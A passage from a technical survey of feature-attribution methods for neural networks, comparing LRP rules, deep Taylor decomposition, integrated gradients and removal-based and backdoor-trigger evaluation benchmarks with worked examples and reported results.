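The value is still $y$, so the prediction does not change. But the library treats the bracket as a constant when it differentiates, so the gradient passes through the strengthened weights and is multiplied by $y/z$. One ordinary gradient call then gives the relevances once its result is multiplied by the input. Networks with unusual layers still need tailoring, and one image network in the same paper needed seven variants of this function. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this by passing relevance along the graph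 of elementary operations that the library records to compute gradients.

The computation requires at least one forward pass and one backward pass, whatever the number of features. Real programs do somewhat more. For example, Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, runs two forward passes and one backward pass. According to its documentation, hidden-layer relevances sum to one, but the code multiplies them by the model's output, so the total is worth checking before comparing magnitudes across programs.

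*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* reports that LRP takes about three times as long as a single forward pass. On VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, LRP produced 204 explanations per second. Integrated gradients, with 25 evaluations per image, produced 5.8 per second, and a method that covers one patch of the image at a time and measures the change produced 2.4. To explain a second class, the program can reuse the stored activations and run only another backward pass, starting from that class's output unit.

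## What justifies one rule over another?

For class A, the small network of the previous section gives relevances of 5 and −1 under the basic rule and 3 and 1 under the positive-only rule. Both pairs add up to the logit of 4, so conservation is no reason to prefer either rule. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, describe an extreme case, a rule that gives every pixel an equal share of the score. This rule conserves the score for every image and never produces a negative relevance when the score is positive.

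A rule can also conserve the logit exactly while assigning very little of it to the features. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, applied several rules to 200 photographs with VGG-16. The basic rule assigned on average 92 percent of the logit to the biases, and the positive-only rule assigned them 16 percent. Both rules accounted for the full logit to within rounding error.

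### Expanding each unit around a root point

Montavon and colleagues wanted to derive the rules from a mathematical model instead of choosing them by trial. Their method, deep Taylor decomposition, starts from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a linear one. If $\tilde x$ is a root point, where the score is zero, then

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde x}(x_i - \tilde x_i)$$

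and each term is the relevance of one feature. For a photograph of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out. The difference between the two then contains only the building.

Finding such a point for a whole network takes a slow search that may fail, and the nearest root can differ from the image by a change too small to see. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand each hidden unit separately. Take a ReLU unit with non-negative inputs and a bias that is zero or negative, and suppose that its sum $z = \sum_i x_i w_i + b$ is positive. Now shrink every input that has a positive weight by the same fraction $t$, and leave the other inputs alone. At $t = 1$ only the bias and the negative contributions remain, so the sum is at or below zero, and it must have crossed zero on the way. With $P = \sum_i x_i w_i^+$ for the total positive contribution, the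 sum at fraction $t$ is $z - tP$, which puts the root at $t = z/P$. An input with a positive weight has moved by $t x_i$, so its term in the expansion is

$$w_i \cdot t x_i = \frac{x_i w_i^+}{P}\,z$$

An input with a negative weight has not moved and receives nothing. This is the positive-only rule.

Other rules follow from the same expansion with a different root point. Unit h₁ of the small network computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), which equals 1 at the input (1, 1). Its roots lie on the line x₂ = 2x₁.

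| Rule | Root point | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.33, 0.67) | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| Positive-only | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| w² | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

So the derivation replaces the choice of a rule with the choice of a root. Montavon and colleagues choose the root based on the range of values the inputs can take. If the inputs can be any number, they use the nearest root, which gives the w² rule. If the inputs cannot be negative, the nearest permitted root may be hard to find, so they search only along the segment described above.

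That restriction is a convenience, and it affects the answer. In the example, the w² root is also non-negative, and it lies closer to the input than the positive-only root (0.45 against 0.5). The point (1, 2) is also a permitted root, and it assigns all of h₁'s relevance to x₂, the input that lowers h₁.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, criticise how the method is extended from one layer to many. In a deep network, the relevance of a hidden unit depends on everything above it. The usual version of the method assumes that this relevance equals the unit's activation times a positive constant. The constant then cancels, and the one-layer rules carry over unchanged. But a different input can change the constant completely, so the assumption holds at best within a linear region, a connected set of inputs over which the network's gradient stays the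 same. The root must also lie in the same region as the input, because elsewhere the gradient may be different and nothing bounds the error.

Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge this region. They also computed the roots that four rules select in a three-layer network with random weights, for 1,000 random inputs. Every rule selected some roots outside the input's region. Some roots produced the same network output as the input, so the difference between such a root and the input cannot explain the output. One untrained network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but this experiment does not show how large the errors are in a trained classifier.

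Sixt and Landgraf's other argument is about whether the root moves when the input changes slightly. If the root stays fixed, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the difference between input and root, which is gradient times input when the root is zero. This would defeat the method's purpose, which was to give something more stable than the gradient. If the root moves with the input, as it does under the positive-only rule, the derivative of the root enters the formula for the layers below. The theory places no limit on that derivative, so they conclude that a suitable choice of roots could justify any explanation.

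This criticism damages the theory much more than the rules. The positive-only rule may still give useful maps, and the derivation is sound for a single unit. But users can no longer cite deep Taylor decomposition as evidence that the rule is reliable, since the same theory supports its competitors. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the theory's proponents later advised mixing the basic, epsilon and gamma rules by depth, and justified this by the properties of the layers and what the user finds understandable, no longer by the range of the inputs.

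### Axioms

Deep Taylor decomposition has no theorem that singles out one answer. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, tried to get one by first stating the properties any attribution should have. They had found that they could not tell from experiments whether a strange result came from the model, the attribution method or the altered images used in the test.

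Their axioms compare the input $x$ with a reference input $x'$:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. This is conservation measured from the reference.
- Sensitivity(a): if the input and the reference differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Completeness implies this, because the one feature that changed has to account for the whole difference.
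- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they are built.

Gradients fail Sensitivity(a) on the small network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

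LRP's basic rule also has this problem, at least when biases keep their share of the relevance, although Sundararajan and colleagues write that LRP avoids it. At x = 2 the hidden unit is inactive and the output consists entirely of the bias of 1. The bias therefore receives all the relevance and x receives none, which satisfies conservation but violates Sensitivity(a).

Their own method, integrated gradients, multiplies the average derivative along the line from reference to input by the change in the feature:

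$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With reference 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. For a real network, a program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the correct value.

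Implementation invariance is where they fault LRP and DeepLIFT. Both replace derivatives by finite ratios, and the chain rule does not hold for those in general. They compare two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

These agree for every input, and both give 1 at (3, 1). At that input, the rules assign the following attributions to x₁ and x₂, with (0, 0) as the reference where a method needs one.

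| Method | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Basic rule, biases left out of the denominator | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Basic rule, biases keep their share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

The objection to LRP therefore depends on how the program treats biases. If biases are assigned their share of the relevance, the basic rule equals gradient times input on such networks, and a gradient depends only on the function the network computes.

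It is also debatable whether an explanation should be invariant in this way. Training can arrive at either set of weights by accident, and someone who wants to know how the features affect the output has no reason to care which. But LRP divides the score along the network's own connections, and f and g subtract the 1 at different stages. Someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its score might therefore accept different explanations for f and g.

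The axioms narrow the choice to a family of methods. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Friedman, from the economics of cost sharing, about methods that satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity (the attribution of a weighted sum of two networks is the weighted sum of their attributions) and the requirement that a feature the function ignores gets zero. According to the theorem, only methods that integrate the gradient along some path from the reference to the input always satisfy all four. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike.

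However, averages over several paths can also treat interchangeable features alike. The Shapley value, for example, switches the features from reference to input one at a time and averages over all possible orders. Take min(x₁, x₂) with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ sets the minimum all along the straight line from reference to input. The Shapley value gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective, and they argue for the straight line partly because it is simple and requires little computation.

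Users must also choose a reference, and for many of them this choice matters more. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the references −1, 0, 0.5 and 1 give attributions of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. All four are correct, since each is the change in output from its reference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference whose score is close to zero, so that the attributions approximately divide the score itself. They warn that a near-zero score is not enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can produce an image with a zero score for "elephant", and using that image as the reference could fill the map with artefacts. The reference should therefore also contain no signal. For images they use black, but they note that random noise would qualify equally well.

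Sarpong and Commey list further candidates, such as the average input, a blurred copy of the image or a random training example. Some methods average over many references drawn from the data, but the user must then choose the distribution. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Even the several theorems that single out integrated gradients as unique fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so they don't show that it is correct for every purpose.

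### The closest conserving flow

In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri gave LRP a different foundation. They treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections and require it to be conserved at every hidden unit. Many flows meet this constraint, so they choose the one most similar to a reference flow taken from the forward pass.

Their measure of resemblance is relative entropy. For two lists of shares $p$ and $q$, each adding up to 1, it is

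$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

and it is zero only when the lists are identical. Gibaru and Nyiri compute it at every unit between the way the flow divides and the way the reference divides, and then take a weighted sum over the units. They prove that exactly one conserving flow brings this sum to zero. It is the flow that splits each unit's relevance in the same proportions as the reference.

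Using the signed contributions as the reference gives the basic rule. Using only the positive contributions gives the positive-only rule, and weighting positive and negative contributions separately gives the alpha-beta rule. Signed contributions need extra care because shares in the ordinary sense cannot be negative. At a unit like h₁, whose shares are 2 and −1, comparing only absolute sizes would also allow shares of ⅔ and ⅓. The definition therefore also requires the signs of the shares to either all match the reference or all be reversed.

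This does little to justify one rule over another. The minimum is always zero, so conservation never forces the flow to depart from the reference, and the optimisation involves no trade-off. It produces each rule because that rule's own proportions were used as the reference. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem turns the choice of a rule into the choice of a reference, without identifying a preferred reference or guaranteeing that the result is faithful to the model.

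The choice of how to measure closeness also affects the rule. Comparing the amounts on each connection instead of the proportions at each unit gives a new rule, called Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation. Suppose that one input contributes 1 to each of two hidden units, which contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. LRP sends 4 through the first unit because it uses only the last layer's contributions. The new rule sends 3.33 because it also uses the equal contributions from the input. However, its result depends on the scale of the hidden units. Multiplying the first unit by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves the function unchanged. The positive-only rule still sends 4 through that unit, but the new rule now sends 4.29, which violates implementation invariance.

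One practical use of the framework is to repair the alpha-beta rule. With α = 2 and β = 1, that rule turned the small network's score of 4 into relevances of 12 and 0, which breaks the conservation constraint. The optimisation instead selects a flow that uses the positive-only rule at units without negative contributions. The relevances are then 5 and −1, which add up to 4.

Gibaru and Nyiri give a reason to prefer some rules to others. They show that the basic rule's map can jump when a ReLU unit switches on, even if the input barely changes. The size of the jump depends on the contributions that cancel at that unit. In the small network, if x₂ stays at 1 while x₁ rises, h₁ becomes active at x₁ = 0.5. Logit A passes smoothly through 1.5 at that point, but the basic rule's relevances jump from 0.5 and 1 to 2.5 and −1. Under the positive-only rule they stay near 0.5 and 1, because a barely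 active unit receives almost no relevance to pass on.

On VGG-16, noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the basic rule's map by 1.5 percent and the other rules' maps by 0.06 to 0.11 percent. Stability is desirable, but it isn't enough to justify a rule, because the rule that gives every pixel an equal share is stable too. No rule is stable everywhere, since any rule's map can change abruptly when a different unit has the largest value in a max-pooling layer.

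### Relevance as the outcome of a game

*Playing the Network Backward*, a May 2026 paper from a group led from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, derives gradients and the alpha-beta family of propagation rules from two-player games. Each game starts at the output being explained and moves back through the network one layer at a time. The results describe equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

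In the first game, the player whose turn it is either stops at the current unit or continues to a random unit in the layer below. Moves along larger weights are more likely, and a move along a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. The best strategy is to continue at active units and stop at inactive ones. The paper proves that the derivative of the score with respect to a feature is the weighted number of visits to that feature on the first player's turn, minus the weighted number on the opponent's.

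In the small network, two routes lead from class A to x₂. The route through h₂ has weights 1 and 1 and never changes the turn, so it counts 1 for the first player. The route through h₁ has weights 2 and −1, so it counts 2 for the opponent. The difference, 1 − 2 = −1, is the derivative of logit A with respect to x₂.

In the second game, the players choose the next unit themselves and earn a bonus for spreading their choices. A temperature parameter sets the size of the bonus. At a temperature of 1, the best strategy is to choose each lower unit with a probability proportional to its contribution, separately for positive and negative contributions. The paper proves that the visits then give exactly the alpha-beta rule on ReLU networks. Deep Taylor decomposition had covered only the positive-only rule in this family.

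The proof covers all values of α and β, because the user sets them as weights in the game. The user also chooses the temperature. With two contributions of 3 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 75 and 25 percent, and a temperature of 0.5 gives 90 and 10 percent. Nothing in the network makes 1 a better choice than 0.5; it is special only because it reproduces the known rule. The paper concludes that the architecture does not determine one game and that other games might give other insights.

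Its experiments also show that the choice of rule depends on what one wants from a map. On ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, the standard alpha-beta setting placed 51 percent of the relevance inside the object's outline. A setting tuned for this measure, with a lower temperature and some other changes, raised that to 71 percent. But it did worse on a score based on removing the highest-ranked pixels, which rose from 6.97 to 7.48 (lower is better).

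A more unusual product of the game is a way to compare two backward calculations directly. The equilibrium strategies define a probability for every route down through the network, and the attribution map keeps only the totals at the pixels. For two sets of route probabilities $\Pi_A$ and $\Pi_B$, the paper uses the Hellinger distance:

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\zeta}\sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

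The sum runs over all routes $\zeta$. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two calculations have no route in common. One backward pass is enough to compute it.

The group applied this distance to a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. An explanation that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the network learned. The distance rose sharply once the first layer was randomised and levelled off near the value for a fully random model. The maps changed much less. On ViT-B/16, the alpha-beta map of the fully randomised network still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original (1 would mean the same pixel ordering), the highest of all the methods tested. For the epsilon rule on VGG-16, the correlation was 0.34.

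The paper's interpretation is that the backward calculation does respond to the weights, but that this information is lost when the routes are added up into a map. The failure still matters, as the paper acknowledges, because a user sees only the map. A large distance is also easy to obtain, because a deep network has an enormous number of routes, and for those that reach the input, even two random networks are almost as far apart as the measure allows. A distance near that maximum can therefore show that two calculations differ, but not whether the difference affects the ranking of the features.

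## Does a high rank mean that the prediction depends on the feature?

People usually read an attribution map as a ranking, with the features that matter most to the prediction at the top. The obvious check is to remove a feature and measure how far the logit falls. In a linear classifier with zero as the reference, the logit falls by exactly the feature's contribution, so the ranking always passes this check. In a deep network, it often fails. Attribution methods also disagree with one another, so they cannot all be right. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

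### From a map to a ranking

How features rank in a map depends on how the user treats the signs of their scores. One example is the linear logit 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 2x₃ with two inputs from the same class.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions at (1, −1, 1) | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| Contributions at (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean of the signed values | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of the absolute values | 3 | 4 | 1 |

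At the first input, the signed ranking puts feature 1 first and feature 2 last, while the absolute ranking puts feature 2 first. Feature 1 is the strongest evidence for the class, but removing feature 2 would change the logit the most, from 1 to 5. The signed ranking is therefore the right one for finding evidence in favour of a class, and the absolute ranking is the right one for finding dependence of any kind.

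The choice between signed and absolute values matters more when averaging over the inputs of a class. Feature 2 has the largest effect in both inputs, but its signed contributions average to zero. The mean absolute value ranks it first but hides that it sometimes counts against the class. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) ranks features across a data set by this mean, using SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value. Such an average only makes sense if a feature means the same thing in every input, which is true of age in a set of medical records but not of the pixel in row 50 and column 80 in a set of photographs.

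People often want to rank groups of features, such as the three colour values of a pixel or the list of numbers, called an embedding, that a text classifier usually uses to represent a word. Ancona and colleagues add up the signed attributions over the three colours, or over the 32 numbers that represent each word in their model of film reviews. The signed sum matches how they remove a pixel or word, which is by setting all of its numbers to zero together. If red contributes 5, green −4 and blue −1 to a linear logit, removing the pixel changes nothing, and the signed sum is correctly zero. Adding up absolute values would give the pixel 10, which might put it at the top of the ranking.

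Grouping pixels into patches has the same effect on a larger scale, because contributions of opposite sign cancel inside a patch. If the groups differ in size, the user must also choose between the sum, which favours large groups, and the mean. Patch size also affects methods that cover part of the image and measure the change in the output. Ancona and colleagues moved grey squares of several sizes over one photograph, and only the larger squares gave a map that focused on the main subject.

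### Removing one feature

Computing leave-one-out scores takes one extra run of the network per feature. Ancona and colleagues write the score in a form that shows how it differs from gradient times input:

$$z_c(x) - z_c(x_{[x_i=0]}) = x_i \cdot \overline{\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}}$$

The bar denotes the derivative averaged as feature $i$ moves from zero to its actual value. Gradient times input uses only the derivative at the end of that path. In the small network, the derivative of logit A with respect to x₁ is 1 for the first half of the path and 5 for the second, which averages to the leave-one-out score of 3.

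Redundancy is a more serious problem. For the score min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the input (1, 1), either feature alone is enough for the full score of 1. Removing one changes nothing, so both leave-one-out scores are zero, and a user might conclude that the score depends on neither feature, even though removing both reduces it to zero. Gradient times input also gives both features zero, because the derivatives at (1, 1) are zero. Integrated gradients from a zero reference gives each feature one half. These values sum to the effect of removing both features, but each overestimates the effect of removing one.

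Interaction between features causes the opposite error. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the two leave-one-out scores add up to 2, which is twice the effect of removing both features.

### Why no single set of numbers predicts every removal

Ancona and colleagues state their requirement about removing sets of features separately for each set size, and call it sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features,

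$$\sum_{i\in S} R_i^c = z_c(x) - z_c(x_{[x_S=0]})$$

where $x_{[x_S=0]}$ is the input with all the features in $S$ set to zero. With n = 1, the attributions must equal the leave-one-out scores. With n equal to the total number of features, the condition is completeness with a zero reference.

The small network shows why the conditions conflict. At (1, 1), the leave-one-out scores for logit A are 3 and −1, so sensitivity-1 requires exactly those attributions, which sum to 2. Removing both features lowers the logit from 4 to 0, so sensitivity-2 requires attributions that sum to 4. No pair of attributions can therefore satisfy both conditions. The basic rule's attributions, 5 and −1, satisfy only sensitivity-2.

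In a linear model, all the methods studied meet the condition for every n, because removing a set of features subtracts exactly those features' terms. The proof of the converse relies on the claim that any nonlinear model contains two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. This claim is slightly too strong, because x₁² + x₂ is nonlinear and has no such pair. On this function, leave-one-out scores and integrated gradients satisfy the condition for every n, but gradient times input gives the first feature a score of 2x₁² and fails even at n = 1. The first two methods require only that the features do not interact, whereas gradient times input also requires each feature's own effect to be linear. The correction makes little practical difference for networks that classify photographs, because the pixels in a photograph interact heavily.

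Ancona and colleagues then measured how close the methods come. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of features of a given size and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the change in the output when those features were removed. They averaged this over about a thousand inputs per data set and repeated it for sets of up to about 80 percent of the features. Leave-one-out scores necessarily did best on the smallest sets and got steadily worse as the sets grew. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP with the epsilon rule suited large sets better. On a shallow network for judging film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum at almost every size, so each word must have contributed nearly independently of the others. On Inception V3, a much deeper image network, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even whether a removal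 would raise or lower the output.

### Removing features in order of rank

Random sets consist mostly of unimportant features, but users care about the highest-ranked ones. Other tests therefore remove features in ranked order and plot the output as they are removed. With a good ranking, the output falls quickly when the most relevant features are removed first, and it should stay high through many removals when the least relevant are removed first. The deletion test is a version of the procedure that removes the most relevant features first. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly.

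Which of two rankings lowers the output more can depend on how many features are removed. In a handwritten zero, Ancona and colleagues found that integrated gradients highlighted the empty space inside the digit and leave-one-out scores did not. Removing pixels in the leave-one-out order lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. Their explanation is that removing a single pixel from the empty centre matters little because its neighbours carry the same information, while removing many of them together matters more.

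Gibaru and Nyiri applied a test of this kind to LRP rules. They divided 200 photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, ranked the patches by summed relevance, and blurred them one by one. Their score, ABPC, is the area under the curve when the least relevant patches are blurred first minus the area when the most relevant are blurred first. A higher score is better, and a random ranking should score about zero. They used VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network whose hidden units can take negative values.

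| Rule | VGG-16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| Basic | 0.053 | 0.216 |
| Positive-only | 0.431 | 0.216 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.431 | – |
| Alpha-beta, weights set by activity | 0.419 | 0.249 |
| Sinkhorn | 0.329 | – |
| Sinkhorn with negative contributions | 0.427 | – |
| Random | −0.001 | – |

The alpha-beta rows and the positive-only score for ConvNeXt-Tiny use the version that conserves relevance at units whose contributions all have the same sign. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the plain rule lost 45 percent of the logit in the median photograph. The row with weights set by activity uses a new rule that sends more of a unit's relevance to its positive contributions when the unit is more active relative to the rest of its layer.

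On VGG-16, the basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input, and it barely beats a random ranking. Half of its map is negative and the signs alternate from pixel to pixel, so the values largely cancel when summed over a patch. The test also removes evidence by blurring, while gradient times input estimates the effect of setting a pixel to zero, which may partly explain the low score. The basic rule and gradient times input differ on ConvNeXt-Tiny because its activation function is not a ReLU, and the basic rule does much better there than the gradient.

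The positive-only and alpha-beta rules have indistinguishable ABPC scores on VGG-16, with an average difference of 0.000 ± 0.003 per photograph. In a second set of photographs, positive-only places 81.6 percent of the relevance on the animal and alpha-beta places 85.5 percent, so agreement on ABPC does not make two maps interchangeable. Gibaru and Nyiri note that their removal tests give higher scores to maps that cover the object, and such a map can score well even if it would hardly change for another class.

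They also ran a test similar to insertion, keeping only the highest-ranked pixels and blurring the rest. With 10 percent of the pixels kept, ConvNeXt-Tiny classified 47 percent of the photographs correctly under the activity-weighted rule and 41 percent under the positive-only rule. Measuring activity on a scale from the layer's lowest value to its highest raised the activity-weighted rule's result to 53 percent.

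### Images unlike any in the training data

A photograph with grey squares in it is unlike anything the network saw during training. If the output drops, the network may have lost evidence, or it may be reacting to the squares. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, consider this shift from the training data a basic flaw of removal tests. Comparing with a random removal order helps, since it also produces unfamiliar images, but the two sets of images may not be equally unfamiliar. One large hole can affect a network quite differently from a hundred scattered dots.

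A network may also recognise the class from the shape of the removed region. If a method highlights a bird precisely and the test blacks out those pixels, a bird-shaped silhouette remains, so a precise map could score worse than a vague one.

Choosing a different filler doesn't fully solve the problem. Ancona and colleagues point out that any replacement value is also a possible real value, so a missing pixel replaced with black gives the network the same input as a pixel that is really black. For images, one can instead predict plausible values from the surrounding pixels, but Ancona and colleagues consider this extremely slow and only marginally better than using a fixed value.

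Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining instead, in a test called ROAR. It removes the top-ranked features from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new network has therefore been trained on images with holes like those in the test images. Yang and colleagues object that the attributions explained the original network, not the new one. Suppose that colour and shape each identify a class, and the original network used only colour. A correct ranking puts colour first, so the test removes it. The new network then learns shape, its accuracy hardly falls, and the ranking looks bad. Retraining measures how much information about the class the removed features held that the others did not. This is useful to know about a data set, but it doesn't show what the original network depended on.

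### Planting the evidence in advance

One way around these difficulties is to build a test where the important features are known. The CLEVR-XAI study did this by asking the network about known objects in its pictures. Yang and colleagues object that the objects cast shadows, so the network's evidence may extend beyond the object's outline.

Their own benchmark, BackX, uses a network with a backdoor. To create the backdoor, they add a faint pattern, the trigger, to a tenth of the training images and relabel those images as one target class. The trained network then assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class. The table gives the results for a trigger at half visibility.

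| Data set | Images with trigger sent to target: normal network | Same: backdoored network | Accuracy on clean images: normal | Same: backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.8% | 100% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.1% | 100% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.0% | 99.8% | 72.4% | 71.7% |

The trigger therefore determines the prediction, and the network otherwise behaves much as before. An attribution for the target class should rank the trigger's pixels first. The test replaces the top-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean original. This leaves no holes, and every intermediate image combines pixels from two versions of the same photograph.

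BackX then measures how often the repaired image still goes to the target class, and what share of the trigger's pixels the ranking found. It also tracks the logits. Let $x$ be the clean image, $\tilde x$ the image with the trigger and $\hat x$ the repaired one. For the target class $t$, the remaining effect of the trigger is

$$\frac{z_t(\hat x) - z_t(x)}{z_t(\tilde x) - z_t(x)}$$

which is 1 if the repair achieved nothing and 0 if it undid the trigger completely. A matching fraction measures how far the logit of the true class has recovered. Checking both guards against a method that finds pixels which merely disrupt the target class. All nine methods in the benchmark were better at lowering the target logit than at restoring the true one.

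In the benchmark, methods based on gradients and on integrated gradients generally beat those that enlarge a coarse map from a late layer, such as Grad-CAM. Of the two, the integration methods were more consistent across data sets. Plain gradients and closely related methods located the trigger better on all three data sets when pixels were ranked by absolute rather than signed values. This makes sense because the sign of a derivative shows whether brightening a pixel would raise the score, not whether the pixel is evidence for the class. The integration methods multiply by the pixel's difference from a reference, so their signs are more informative, and they depended less on taking absolute values.

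Yang and colleagues compared explaining the logit with explaining the softmax probability. The gradient and integration methods found more of the trigger when explaining the logit, while the Grad-CAM type did better with the probability. For the gradient methods, neither choice was consistently better on the other measure, how often the repaired image was still classified as the target. The gap between the two choices narrowed as the number of classes increased. The paper is unclear about which one the integration methods explained in its final comparison, since the main text says logits and the appendix says probabilities.

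The benchmark excludes LRP and DeepLIFT because they violate axioms such as completeness and implementation invariance. This is an odd reason, since the plain gradient, one of the nine methods included, also violates completeness. Gradient times input is missing too, so its users can only extrapolate from the results for related methods.

A trigger is also unusually simple evidence because it determines the class by itself, while the evidence for a cat is spread over ears, fur and whiskers, which can partly substitute for one another. Nor is the planted trigger an exact ground truth. More visible triggers were not easier to locate, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to how easily a network learns them. The network may also need only part of a clear pattern, in which case a correct explanation would omit the rest and score lower.

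### What complete attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves a limit that no better test could remove for every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is measured relative to the model's average output over the reference inputs. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it.

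The question that they ask is how the output behaves when a feature changes by a limited amount, for example whether it rises or falls. A single feature is enough to see the difficulty. Compare two functions at x = 2, with zero as the reference:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and 2 at the input x = 2, so completeness requires an attribution of 2 for each. But near x = 2, f rises with x and g falls. The attribution correctly gives the effect of removing the feature, since setting x to zero lowers either output by 2, but it doesn't show how a small increase in x would change the output.

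The theorem extends this to many features. Suppose that a user sees only the attribution and must decide between two behaviours near the input. Take the rates of correct decisions that the user can guarantee for every model with the first behaviour and for every model with the second. Then

$$\text{first rate} + \text{second rate} \le 1$$

which a coin flip also achieves. The proof bends the function outside the neighbourhood of interest until the attribution takes any desired value. It needs a reference that lies partly outside that neighbourhood, and a class of models flexible enough to bend. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough.

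Bilodeau and colleagues do not derive a result for LRP, but the same pair of functions can be used to test it. Written as a network, g has one hidden unit that contributes 6 to the output and another that contributes −4. The positive-only rule ignores the second unit and gives x a relevance of 2, the same as for f, so its user cannot tell the functions apart either. Gradient times input gives 2 for f and −2 for g because it includes the local slope. The basic rule gives the same two values if the biases keep their share.

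Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient is enough to answer such questions perfectly when the changes are sufficiently small. It can fail when a change is large enough for the slope to vary.

They also looked at averages, since a worst case need not be typical. For the functions $ax^n - x$ at x = 1, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable reference, a complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of the functions. They then trained ten networks on each of several standard data sets and varied features by up to 10 percent of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method did about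 as well as guessing.

Removal tests can still be useful despite these results, because replacing a feature with its reference value is different from changing it slightly. A user can still learn something from a complete attribution about which pixels the score came from, but a loan applicant can't rely on one to find out whether a slightly higher income would help.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replies that the theorem is unsurprising, because nobody expects a linear summary to capture a model with many linear pieces. This understates the result, since g has only two pieces. The paper also gives its own impossibility result, for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing the prediction to groups of features instead. Groups would help with the redundancy example above, where the pair has a clear effect but neither feature does alone.

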